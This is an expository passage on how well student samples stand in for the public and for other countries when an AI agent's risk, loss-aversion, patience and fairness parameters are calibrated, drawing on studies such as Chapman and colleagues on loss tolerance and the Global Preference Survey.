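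The public was less cautious than the students about losses but more cautious about gains. Offered $5.90 for certain or an even chance of $15 or nothing, only 39 percent of the public gambled, compared with 49 percent of the students. The gamble was worth $7.50 on average and carried no risk of losing money. Making a student-based agent more willing to gamble in general would therefore bring it closer to the public on losses but move it further away on gains.

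Experts did not predict this difference. Chapman and colleagues asked 87 economists to guess how many people would take the $10 and $12 bet. The average guess was 31 percent for the students, close to the true 28, and 30 percent for the public, half the true figure. Only 10 percent of the economists said they would take the bet themselves. Chapman and colleagues say they had not expected the gap either, and they found it only because their method could offer people bets that lose on average. The economists knew students well and seem to have assumed that everyone else was much the same. Designers who set λ by what seems reasonable to them and their colleagues could easily make the same mistake.

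### From one bet to a measured λ

A single choice can't separate a person's attitude to losses from the curvature of their value function, so Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for each participant from a series of choices between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble. Their procedure, DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), selects the most informative question for that person given their earlier answers, and allows for the chance that some answers are mistakes. It starts by treating every λ from 0.1 to 4.5 as equally likely. The average starting guess is therefore 2.3, which means a participant counts as loss averse until their answers indicate otherwise.

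The data on the public come from two samples. The 1,000 adults already described answered a 20-question and a 10-question version in early 2020. Another 2,000 adults answered the 10-question version in 2015, and 1,465 of them answered it again about six months later. A second group of 369 Pittsburgh students took the 10-question version in 2019. Chapman and colleagues also used *price lists*, an older method in which a person goes down a table of choices and marks the row where they would switch from one option to the other.

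| Measure | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Took the bet of +$10 or −$12 | 60% | 28% |
| Loss tolerant, 20 questions | 57% | 32% |
| Loss tolerant, 10 questions, same people | 47% | 22% |
| Loss tolerant, 10 questions, 2015 public and 2019 students | 55% | 16% |
| Loss tolerant, price list that varies the possible loss | 54% | 35% |
| Loss tolerant, price list that varies the sure amount | 42% | 23% |

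About half of the public was loss tolerant, compared with about a quarter of the students. The spread within the public matters as much to a designer as the midpoint. In the 20-question version, a third of the adults had a λ below 0.57 and another third above 1.23. An agent with a λ of 0.57 would accept an even chance of winning $10 or losing $17. The meta-analytic mean of 1.955 lies in the most loss-averse third of the American public.

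Most of the gap seems to come from the students' age and education. Chapman and colleagues found that 31 percent of the 138 people in the public sample who were under 35 and had a college education were loss tolerant, almost the same as the 32 percent of students. The subgroup is small, and chance alone could move its figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. But its members came through YouGov like the rest of the public sample, so differences in recruitment and payment are unlikely to explain the gap. Student data appear to describe young graduates fairly well, which would suit an agent that serves them.

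Within each range of λ, students and the public also responded to the odds in broadly the same way. They differed mainly in how many people fell into each range. This suggests that a designer could correct a student sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. But very few students were highly loss tolerant, so the corrected estimate would depend on a handful of people.

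The estimates are reasonably stable, since 71 percent of the adults whom DOSE classed as loss tolerant in 2015 were in the same class six months later. Loss-tolerant people also reported more recent gambling and more financial shocks, such as unemployment or a major repair, and they owned fewer financial assets. These links are weak. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in λ went with a fall of about an eighth of a standard deviation in gambling. Chapman and colleagues can't tell whether loss tolerance leads people into losses or whether people who have lost a lot become used to it. Neither explanation gives a good reason for an agent to copy a user's low λ. In the first case the agent would repeat a habit that harms the user, and in the second the low λ may be partly a result of the user's bad luck.

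### Does the method create the difference?

Many researchers think that common ways of measuring λ inflate it, which is a serious objection to reading all this as a difference between populations. If they are right, the high values in the literature reflect the questions more than the students. Walasek and Stewart found in 2015 that loss aversion appeared when possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses only to $20, and disappeared when both had the same range. Someone who sees many large gains and few large losses may come to regard a $20 loss as extreme.

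Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reran tasks with which Mrkva and colleagues (2020) had reported loss aversion even for small sums. They got the same result with the original tasks, then removed the features that treated losses differently from gains, such as unequal amounts, losses that grew from one question to the next, and a built-in advantage for leaving things as they were. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Moderating Loss Aversion*, reports that the revised tasks showed no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 people, and classes the outcome as mixed.

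The problem also affects earlier studies of the public. Chapman and colleagues discuss a study by von Gaudecker and colleagues (2011) that reported a median λ of 2.38 for a general population. None of the 56 gambles shown to participants lost money on average. If people measure outcomes from zero, as most such studies assume, such a task can't identify strong loss tolerance, because loss-tolerant and loss-neutral people would both accept every fair or favourable bet.

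Chapman and colleagues gave students and the public nearly identical surveys, with gains and losses drawn from the same range, so a flaw common to both surveys can't easily explain why the two groups answered so differently. Their students also resembled those in other researchers' studies. Across eleven earlier studies, which used various methods and mostly took place in laboratories, an average of 33 percent of participants were loss tolerant.

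Their price lists provide a further check and show how much the method matters. For the same 1,000 adults, the loss-tolerant share ranged from 42 to 57 percent across the four procedures. The difference between students and the public was larger than this 15-point range, at 19 to 39 percentage points depending on the comparison. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that the public is more loss tolerant than students, but not that any single figure, such as 57 percent, is the correct share.

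The result doesn't depend on the fitted model either. In the online appendix to *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman and colleagues counted who had accepted at least one gamble that loses on average. With the longer version, 64 percent of the public and 35 percent of the students had done so. DOSE adapts its questions to each person, so not everyone saw equally bad gambles, but everybody answered the fixed question about the $10 and $12 bet.

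Two other explanations concern the survey itself. People may gamble freely with money that a researcher has just given them, because losing it doesn't feel like a loss. Participants who thought this way would have treated even the worst outcome as a smaller gain. A model based on this idea predicted 59 percent of the choices in the longer version, against 74 percent for the standard model, and it did even worse in the shorter one. Participants might also have answered carelessly, but 90 percent of the public sample passed all three attention checks, and 53 percent of those who passed were loss tolerant. Among the slower half of respondents, 58 percent were.

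It is still unclear how these results fit with the rest of the literature. Brown and colleagues found few study characteristics that were substantially correlated with the mean estimate, yet if populations differ this much, studies of the general public should report a lower λ than studies of students. This may be because studies of different populations also used different methods, some of which could not detect loss tolerance.

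Another is that an average can hide a large loss-tolerant group. If five people have a λ of 0.6 and five have a λ of 3.3, their mean is 1.95, although half of them are loss tolerant. In real samples, high values tend to pull the mean above the median. In 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median of people's individual λ values, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A designer who uses a mean instead of a median may therefore double an agent's loss aversion, even with the same reference population. Skew is only part of the answer, since a median of 1.71 still implies that most people in a sample were loss averse.

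More samples of the public would help settle the matter. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Delavande and colleagues in which 43 percent of a representative sample were loss tolerant. That is lower than most of the Chapman team's own figures for the public, but well above its figures for students.

### Crowd workers and other substitutes

Researchers who want a broader sample than students often use crowd workers, because a representative sample is expensive. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) compared all three groups by giving a paid survey of many behaviours to nearly every undergraduate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a representative sample of Americans, and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to the American Economic Association, Snowberg and Yariv added a couple of hundred students from the University of British Columbia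 in case Caltech's were too unusual.

Snowberg and Yariv reached a more reassuring conclusion than Henrich and colleagues. Correlations between behaviours were similar in all the samples, so traits that went together among students tended to go together among the public. The students who volunteer for laboratory experiments differed from other students in only a few respects. The setting also did not seem to matter when Snowberg and Yariv invited nearly 100 Caltech students to take the survey again under different conditions.

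This is less reassuring for calibration than for research. An economist can learn from students whether patient people also save more, if the correlation is the same everywhere. But a designer who needs a value for λ needs the level, which can differ widely between populations even when correlations agree. Snowberg and Yariv describe students' behaviour as offering bounds on that of other populations. In the studies above, students were at the ungenerous end in economic games and at the cautious end for losses. A designer can use such a student estimate to infer whether the public's value is probably higher or lower, but not by how much.

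Crowd workers also differ from the wider public in age, education and income. Snowberg and Yariv report the backgrounds of their crowd workers and representative sample in an online appendix. Only 1 percent of the crowd workers were 65 or older, compared with 13 percent of the representative sample, and 2 percent were retired, compared with 18 percent. Ten percent of the crowd workers had no education beyond high school, compared with 20 percent of the representative sample, and 32 percent earned less than $20,000 a year, compared with 17 percent. If an agent that advises people about pensions were calibrated against crowd workers, its reference population would include almost no one of pension age.

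Snowberg and Yariv also found more noise in the answers of both non-student samples than in the students' answers. People who answer less consistently get a lower fitted choice precision, β, so replacing students with a more representative sample may make the agent more erratic as well as more typical. Some of that noise may be inattention, which the designer would have to separate from real choice, as with any fitted β.

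## How much do attitudes to risk, delay and fairness differ between countries?

In every country studied, people take more risk for a gain when the chance of winning is small than when it is large, and many prefer money now to more money later. Researchers have found no society where people play bargaining games purely for profit. These tendencies vary in strength between countries, sometimes enough to reverse an agent's choice, but they vary even more between individuals in the same country.

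### The same bets in thirty countries

The most detailed comparison of risk-taking between countries is *All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019), which analyses the choices of 2,939 students in 30 countries on all the inhabited continents. The researchers chose students because similar groups make countries easier to compare.

Each student considered 28 bets on paper: 14 with only gains, 13 with only losses, and one that mixed a gain with a loss. For each of the first 27, the student chose between the bet and each of a list of sure amounts. The point where the student switched gives the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount the student values as much as the bet. For the mixed bet, the list varied the possible loss. The experimenters then drew one choice at random and paid it out, taking any loss from money they had given the student for that purpose. They adjusted the sums for purchasing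 power, so a €20 prize bought roughly the same in every country. A student who always chose the option with the higher average payoff could expect to earn about €18 for an hour's work.

L'Haridon and Vieider fitted a version of prospect theory in which value rises in a straight line for gains and falls along a steeper line for losses. Apart from loss aversion, this leaves the decision weights to account for people's attitudes to risk. A probability p has the weight

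w(p) = exp(−k(−ln p)ˢ).

The *sensitivity*, s, determines how closely the weight follows the probability. If s and k are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If s is below 1, going from no chance to a small chance counts for a lot, while going from 50 to 60 percent counts for less than it should. The other parameter, k, raises or lowers the whole curve. A higher k gives less weight to the chance of winning or losing, so k measures pessimism for gains and optimism for losses. The paper's symbols for s and k are α and β, which usually stand for the curvature of value and for choice precision.

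Across all 30 countries, sensitivity was 0.60 for gains and 0.64 for losses, k was 0.91 for gains and 0.94 for losses, and λ was 1.94. An agent with these settings values a one-in-eight chance of €20 at €4.88, almost twice its average payout of €2.50. It values a seven-in-eight chance of €20 at €15.26, below its average payout of €17.50. It accepts a 50-50 bet that could lose €10 only if it could also win about €19 or more.

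### Risk and national income

Students in poorer countries took more risk over gains than students in richer ones. They were also more loss averse, and their answers were noisier. L'Haridon and Vieider related each parameter to the gap between a country's income per head and that of the United States, the richest country in their sample. For loss aversion the result was

λ = 1.611 + 0.194 × ln(US income / country's income).

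At a tenth of US income, the logarithm is about 2.30, which gives a λ of about 2.06. The table uses the same regression for all the parameters, assuming a male student at a public university in a country with US levels of inequality.

| Prediction of the fitted model | US income | A tenth of US income |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.61 | 2.06 |
| Value of a one-in-eight chance of €20 | €3.36 | €5.00 |
| Value of an even chance of €20 | €9.36 | €10.10 |
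| Value of a seven-in-eight chance of €20 | €16.19 | €15.78 |
| Gain needed to accept an even chance of losing €10 | €17.75 | €18.75 |
| Standard deviation of the error in valuing a €20 gain | €3.10 | €4.60 |

Between the two columns λ rises by 28 percent, but the gain that students need before they accept the mixed bet rises by only 6 percent. The reason is that λ depends on the decision weights as well as on the bet itself:

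λ = (weight of an even chance of gain × gain) / (weight of an even chance of loss × loss).

Students in poorer countries give more weight to an even chance of winning and less to an even chance of losing. This raises their λ (loss aversion) even if they demand nearly the same gain as everyone else. If a designer combines the poorer country's λ of 2.06 with the American weights, the agent will demand a gain of €22.67 to risk losing €10, nearly €4 more than the students it is supposed to resemble.

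Income is also a poor guide to λ in individual countries. L'Haridon and Vieider's *Supplement to “All over the map”* (2019) reports λ values of 1.61 for the United States, 1.47 for Germany, 1.82 for Vietnam, 2.75 for Nigeria and 2.88 for Nicaragua. Britain, although rich, has an estimated λ of 2.86. With each country's own weights, an American agent needs a gain of about €18 to accept a bet with an even chance of losing €10, while a British or Nicaraguan agent needs about €22. If the gain is €20, the American agent accepts and the other two refuse. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true gap in λ between Nicaragua and the United States could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8.

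Estimates of loss aversion (λ) also depend on the formula. When L'Haridon and Vieider allowed the value function to curve, the American λ fell from 1.61 to 1.31, a drop two-thirds as large as the 0.45 difference between the two income levels in the table. Poorer countries were more loss averse under either formula. A designer can therefore compare countries within this study, but should not compare its λ for one country with another team's λ for a different country if the formulas differ.

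### Rich people and rich countries

Within a country, richer people usually take more risk than poorer people, but people in richer countries tend to take less risk than people in poorer countries. L'Haridon and Vieider found the cross-country pattern surprising because researchers had generally expected poor countries to be more cautious. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026), also reports that people with higher incomes are more willing to take risks, but that average willingness is frequently lower in more developed countries.

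A designer therefore can't use the comparison between countries to adapt an agent to its user's income. Doing so would make a poor American's agent take more risks than a rich American's, even though poorer people within a country tend to be more cautious.

The pattern between countries might arise because students in poor countries come from unusually rich families. Vieider and other colleagues tested this explanation in Ethiopia, the poorest country in the sample, by giving the same kind of task to a representative sample of its rural population. The villagers' attitudes to risk resembled those of the Ethiopian students, and they too took more risk than Western students. This is good evidence against the explanation, though it comes from one country. It gives less reason to trust student estimates of λ, because American students are much more loss averse than the American public, and nobody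 knows how large that gap is in most of the other countries.

Culture might also explain some of the differences. In *Risk Preferences Around the World*, Rieger, Wang and Hens surveyed economics students in 53 countries and measured culture with scales devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They found that attitudes to risk depended on economic conditions, individualism and how far a culture avoids uncertainty. L'Haridon and Vieider found that the same scales explained almost nothing, and they criticised the 53-country survey for asking about gains and losses in different ways.

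The two results conflict less than they seem to. The test of culture in L'Haridon and Vieider's supplement compares students with others in the same country, so it can't detect the effect of an attitude that everyone in a country shares. National culture could therefore still matter, and it is hard to separate from national income because the two often vary together. Income remained a strong predictor when they controlled for geography, the quality of institutions and the origins of the legal system, but that doesn't show that income causes the difference. They list competing models of how economic growth and attitudes to risk could shape each other.

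### Testing the form of the model

A designer who uses one formula in every country and changes only its settings assumes that the formula suits everyone. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), a team led by the psychologist Kai Ruggeri tested this assumption for prospect theory by repeating Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They used 17 of the original questions and changed only the currencies and amounts.

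Many of the questions work in pairs. In the best-known pair, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and then between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should choose the same prize both times. Many people choose the 3,000 in the first choice and the 4,000 in the second. Researchers can detect this pattern by comparing the two choices, without fitting any parameters.

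When the data from all countries were pooled, 94 percent of the questions and 12 of the 13 contrasts gave the original result, though the effects were usually weaker than in 1979. Replication depended more on the question than on the country. Between 69 and 94 percent of the questions replicated in each country, while some questions replicated in every country and one replicated in only 15 percent of them. The weakest result was the *reflection effect*, in which people avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses.

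L'Haridon and Vieider also found that behaviour was least regular for losses. Sensitivity to probability was below 0.9 in every country for gains, but for losses it ranged from nearly 1 in Guatemala to less than 0.3 in Nigeria. The model's form therefore seems safest to reuse for gains, but many of the limits a designer wants to set concern losses.

Fourteen of the 19 countries in Ruggeri's replication were European and none was African, and two-thirds of the participants had been to university. The choices were also hypothetical. So the replication shows that the patterns extend well beyond the original students, but not that they hold for everyone. A separate question is whether people in different cultures follow different rules or the same rule with different settings.

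### Patience

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between money now and more money later. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later amount went up to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it went down to $510 and then $505. The $500 was about a tenth of average monthly household income in the US, and the immediate amount in other countries was about the same share of local income.

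These choices put limits on the discount factor γ. If value is proportional to money, someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year has an annual γ below 0.91, and someone who prefers $500 now even to $750 in a year has one below 0.67.

The researchers combined all the answers into a score from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient). The average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. People were less patient in countries with lower incomes, greater inequality or very high inflation.

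Ruggeri and colleagues also looked for five patterns that a constant γ can't explain. One is *present bias*, where a person takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but waits for the $550 when both payments are a year further away. With a constant γ, the person would choose the same way both times, because the payments are a year apart in each case. All five patterns appeared in every country, and 54 percent of the participants showed at least one. A designer who wants to imitate human patience may therefore need to change the standard formula as well as its settings. A designer who wants a consistent agent has a reason not to copy these patterns from any country.

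Inflation makes the national scores harder to interpret. If prices rise by 50 percent a year, 110 pesos next year will buy what about 73 pesos buy today, so even a perfectly patient person should take 100 pesos now. An agent that copied the γ estimated from such choices would treat people's expectations about prices as impatience, and might then neglect later benefits that inflation does not affect, such as better health.

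The Global Preference Survey avoids some of this problem by telling people to assume there is no inflation. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 percent of the world's population. Each country has a representative sample, usually of about 1,000 people. The questions cover patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours or punish unfair treatment.

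The survey measures both patience and willingness to take risks by combining a series of five hypothetical choices with people's ratings of themselves. The researchers selected the questions that best predicted choices for real money in an earlier experiment in Germany. After trials in 22 countries, the polling company Gallup translated the questions into each language and back again to check the meaning. These steps make the answers easier to compare, but a 7 out of 10 for willingness to take risks may not mean the same in Lagos as in Berlin. This problem matters more for risk, because self-ratings make up 53 percent of the risk measure and 29 percent of the patience measure.

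The ten most patient countries were all in western Europe or the English-speaking world, which suggests that inflation doesn't explain all the differences in patience. The ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East. Sub-Saharan Africa was 0.34 standard deviations above the world average for risk-taking and western Europe 0.11 below it, using the standard deviation among individuals worldwide. This broadly agrees with the results for students, despite the very different methods.

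The survey also shows that patience is highest in middle age in the richer countries that belong to the OECD, but declines throughout adult life elsewhere. An adjustment that makes a young sample represent all ages in one group of countries may therefore fail in the other.

How countries rank on patience depends partly on the measure used. *Universal time preference* combines national figures from several projects into one measure, which correlates at 0.89 with patience in the Global Preference Survey but at only 0.61 with a discount factor from a survey of 53 countries. The combined measure includes data from both surveys, so they probably correlate less with each other than these figures suggest.

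### Fairness in small-scale societies

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Among students, the average offer is usually 40 to 45 percent of the sum, and offers of 20 percent are rejected about half the time.

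Early comparisons of students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta found little difference in how they played the ultimatum game. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich then found much lower offers among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) extended the comparison to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to nearly 60 percent, with the highest in Lamalera, a fishing and trading village in Indonesia.

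| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below half, so an agent can't assume that a more generous offer is always safer. The best offer for a selfish proposer also depends on the society. If an agent has 100 to divide and offers 20, it keeps 72 on average at the Machiguenga rejection rate for low offers, but only about 46 at the Hadza rate. Among the Hadza it would do better to offer an even split, as long as nobody rejects even splits.

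Henrich and colleagues found that people shared more in societies where they traded more in markets and where daily life rewarded cooperation more. Age, sex, wealth and education did not consistently explain individuals' behaviour, some of which seemed to reflect everyday habits of sharing and exchange. The samples were small, with only ten pairs in two of the societies, and different researchers ran the games at different sites. But differences between researchers are unlikely to explain all the variation, since the same researchers ran a related game with identical rules among students in Michigan and among the Machiguenga. Each player could withdraw a limited amount from a common fund, and the experimenters increased whatever remained by half and divided it equally among the group. On average, the students left 43 percent of what they could have taken and the Machiguenga left 22 percent.

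Comparisons based on students can miss differences between societies. On their own, the five student samples from three continents would have suggested that fairness is much the same everywhere. The 30-country study of risk could have missed differences in the same way, since university students from different countries may resemble one another more than their compatriots do. A country, or even a people, is also not always the right unit of comparison. Hadza in a large camp, for example, offered 40 percent on average, while those in small camps offered 27 percent.

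### Differences within countries

National averages can differ greatly even when individuals differ much more. To compare the two, researchers calculate the share of a trait's total variance that lies between countries. The last column of the table converts this share into the reduction in typical (root-mean-square) error when an agent predicts a person's trait from the average of that person's country instead of the average of everyone in the study.

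| Study | Trait | Variance between countries | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L'Haridon and Vieider | Loss aversion | about 30% | about 16% |
| L'Haridon and Vieider | Pessimism about gains | 13.3% | 7% |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | Discounting score | at most 20% | at most 11% |
| Falk and colleagues | Patience | 13.5% | 7% |
| Falk and colleagues | Altruism | 12.3% | 6% |
| Falk and colleagues | Risk-taking | 9.0% | 5% |

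Measurement error makes the between-country shares of variance look smaller than they are, because random variation in people's answers counts as a difference between individuals. Falk and colleagues estimate that under a very pessimistic assumption about this error, the true shares would be about three times as high, and most of the variance would still be within countries. L'Haridon and Vieider estimated noise separately from preferences, which may be one reason their share for loss aversion is larger.

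For an agent that serves one person, nationality is weak evidence about what that person wants. Asking the user a few questions could easily be more informative. Other easily observed traits don't help much either. L'Haridon and Vieider's model explained little more of the variation when they added characteristics such as sex, age, height, grades and field of study. By contrast, a handful of national indicators explained roughly 40 to 70 percent of the differences between countries.

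National averages matter more for an agent that applies one setting to a whole population. If the setting is too cautious for most people in a country, most of the errors go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Some pairs of countries are also much further apart than the overall shares suggest. If discounting scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Argentine in Ruggeri's study is less patient than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 92 percent of the time.

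Loss aversion varies more between countries than any other trait in the table, but its worldwide evidence is the least representative. The Global Preference Survey has no questions about losing money, and the 30-country study used only students. *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences* (Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues, 2022) measured loss aversion with real payments and demographically representative samples, but only in eight European countries. Preferences in those samples were linked to age, gender, income and some personal values. A designer with users in Lagos or Managua has no comparable data on the public there, and has to choose between data on students in the right country and data on a broader sample from elsewhere.

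## Do people in different cultures use different decision rules?

In most experiments that compare cultures, people appear to use the same decision rules, but with different parameter values or in different circumstances. The evidence comes largely from students in a few countries. One finding is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because a well-known bias appears in some camps of Tanzanian foragers but not in others.

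The distinction determines what a designer has to change in an agent. Suppose people in one country use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information, and take the first job offer that reaches their aspiration level. If people in a second country do the same with a higher aspiration level, the designer changes one number. If people in the second country instead collect offers for a month and compare them side by side, the agent needs a different program, because no aspiration level will make it choose as they do.

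Whether two groups count as following different rules also depends on the model. In an invented example, a shop sells 100 loaves one week, 104 the next and 112 the week after. A trend follower expects the last rise of 8 to repeat and forecasts 120. A trend reverser expects half of that rise to disappear and forecasts 108. One formula covers both:

forecast = latest value + k × latest change,

where k is 1 for the follower and −0.5 for the reverser. A designer who allows any k can fit either person. One who assumes that trends never reverse, and so rules out negative values, will get a k of 0 for the reverser. The resulting agent forecasts 112, which neither person does.

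### Expecting trends to continue

In *Culture, Change, and Prediction*, Ji, Nisbett and Su (2001) tested for this kind of difference among 48 American students in Michigan and 63 Chinese students in Beijing. Each student saw 12 graphs with three points each, such as world economic growth of 3.2, 2.8 and 2.0 percent in successive periods. The students gave probabilities, totaling 100 percent, that the line would go up, go down or stay level. On every graph, the Americans gave the existing trend a higher probability of continuing than the Chinese students did. The gap was wider when the trend was accelerating, as the decline in growth was in this example, so an agent with a single k for all trends could miss part of the difference.

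In another of their studies, 75 Americans and 58 Chinese drew the next two points themselves. The Americans tended to extend the line, and a larger share of the Chinese drew at least one reversal. The groups also differed on a question without graphs. Chinese students put the chance that a school chess champion of three years would lose the next game against the strongest opponent at 53 percent on average, compared with 29 percent for Americans.

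Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*, attribute such results to different styles of thinking, with East Asians attending to the whole situation and Westerners concentrating on the main object and its category. Ji later found that Canadian children aged 7 to 11 predicted stability more often than Chinese children did, so the difference seems to begin in childhood.

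But the groups overlap a good deal. When Ji and colleagues asked students to pick the curve that best described their happiness over a lifetime, 22 percent of the Chinese and 12 percent of the Americans chose one particular U shape, while most students in both groups chose something else.

The same person may also hold both expectations. In experiments reported in *Cultural Sharing in a Global Village* (2009), European Americans predicted more change in share prices and the weather after seeing a yin-yang symbol, especially if they were familiar with such symbols. Psychologists have failed to replicate many other effects of brief cues like this, so this result is tentative. It fits the view of Weber and Morris (2009) that American and Chinese judgments differ because different ways of interpreting a situation come to mind more readily to each group, not because the two peoples have fixed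 mentalities.

If so, a designer should estimate how often people use each rule rather than average the rules. For example, a population split equally between the two bakery forecasters has an average k of 0.25, and an agent with that k forecasts 114 loaves, a number nobody in the population would give.

### Risk and family support

Chinese students take more financial risk than American students, a finding that Chew, Ebstein and Lu (2022) call robust. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions* (Hsee and Weber, 1999), 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai chose between sure sums and coin flips. On a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 8, the Chinese students averaged 4.2 and the Americans 3.4. Both groups had predicted the opposite, so a designer who relied on national reputation would have adjusted an agent in the wrong direction.

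Hsee and Weber's *cushion hypothesis* was that the Chinese students could take more risk because relatives would help them after a loss. Relatives can make up for lost money but not for a bad mark or an ineffective medicine, so the gap should appear only in financial choices. The results from 66 students in Ohio and 65 in Shanghai matched this prediction. The Chinese students were more willing to choose a risky share over a savings account, but the groups hardly differed on whether to write a provocative essay or take an unpredictable headache drug.

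The Chinese students could also ask more people for money, 6.5 on average compared with 3.4 for the American students. When Hsee and Weber controlled for this number, nationality no longer had a significant effect on investment choices. Its t statistic fell by about 40 percent, and with only 131 students it is hard to tell whether the remaining difference was due to chance.

Their companion study, *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception* (Weber and Hsee, 1998), examined whether people in different countries saw risk differently. It asked students in the United States, China, Poland and Germany to price 12 investments and rate the riskiness of each from 0 to 100. On average, the Chinese students offered more than the Americans ($487 against $320) and saw less risk (42 against 52). In every country, between 67 and 76 percent of students offered less for investments they considered riskier.

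Weber and Hsee concluded that attitudes to perceived risk were much the same in all four groups. This would mean that the groups use the same decision rule but perceive risks differently. The evidence for a shared rule is weaker than the evidence for different perceptions, because the average American price fell more than twice as steeply with perceived risk as the average Chinese price, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

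A designer who overlooks the outcomes a person actually faces will misestimate that person's loss aversion. Suppose someone weighs losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains (λ = 1.955, the average from the loss-aversion literature) and is offered an even chance of winning $1,200 or losing $1,000. Alone, this person values the bet at 600 − 977.50, or −$377.50, and refuses. If relatives would cover half of any loss, the value becomes 600 − 488.75, or about $111, and the person accepts. A designer who sees only the acceptance will infer a λ below 1.2. An agent with that λ may then take the same bet for a user whose relatives won't help.

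A writer on the blog Cognition and Culture argues that the gap in risk-taking between Americans and Chinese is "barely cultural" if people in both groups take equal risks when they have equal support. The gap also doesn't extend to all of East Asia or all kinds of risk. Chuang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) found that professional baseball shows more signs of low-risk strategy in Japan than in North America, and that Japanese fans also prefer such strategies.

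### Rules and their environments

The student with helpful relatives and the user without them illustrate *ecological rationality*, an idea that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed. How good a heuristic is depends on the environment, so the same rule can succeed in one place and fail in another.

The two bakery forecasters show how large the effect can be. The same first three weeks of sales could precede different fourth weeks. If the shop is new and word is spreading, it might sell 119 loaves in the fourth week, so the trend follower's forecast of 120 is off by 1 and the reverser's forecast of 108 is off by 11. If a holiday caused the last rise and sales drop back to 107, the trend follower is off by 13 and the reverser by 1.

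An agent that copies its forecasting rule from people therefore depends on their environment resembling its own. The designer can check whether rises tend to be followed by further rises in both environments. With enough records to do this, though, the designer could choose k from them without the people. Human rules are most useful where outcomes are rare or slow to arrive, which is also where it is hardest to tell whether the rule fits. The experiments by Ji and colleagues don't show which students forecast better, because nobody scored the predictions against later events.

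### Confidence

Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, compared how well people in different countries know the limits of their knowledge. They gave 62 people in Beijing, mostly students, and 44 students in Michigan the same 29 questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. For each answer, participants stated a probability from 50 to 100 percent that they were right. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. Median overconfidence was 13 percentage points for the Chinese and 7 for the Americans. It was 8 in a Japanese sample of 92, so this was not a general difference between East and West.

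The Chinese judgments were about as accurate overall, because they separated right answers from wrong ones better. This makes their overconfidence easy to correct. The Chinese participants said they were completely certain of 48 percent of their judgments, and about 83 percent of those were right. If an agent learned its confidence from them and asked for help only when it was less than 95 percent sure, it would act alone on answers that were wrong about one time in six. A designer could fix this by treating "100 percent" as 83 percent, without changing the rule for when the agent asks for help.

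### Ownership among the Hadza

The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. When the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, about 90 percent of each group refused to swap. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar experiment with 91 Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania who share most of their food and own little. Each person received one of two packets of biscuits, and later one of two lighters, and each time could swap it for the other. The items were assigned at random, so people with no attachment to theirs should swap about half the time.

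Hadza in remote camps swapped 53 percent of the time. In camps near a village that tourists visit, the rate was only 25 percent, so about a quarter of people there kept an item they would have passed over in a free choice. Migration is an unlikely explanation, since few friendships or family ties connected the camps on opposite sides of the lake. Tourist traffic had grown from about one car a week in 1995 to between 10 and 20 in 2010, so a measurement of the Hadza could go out of date within a generation.

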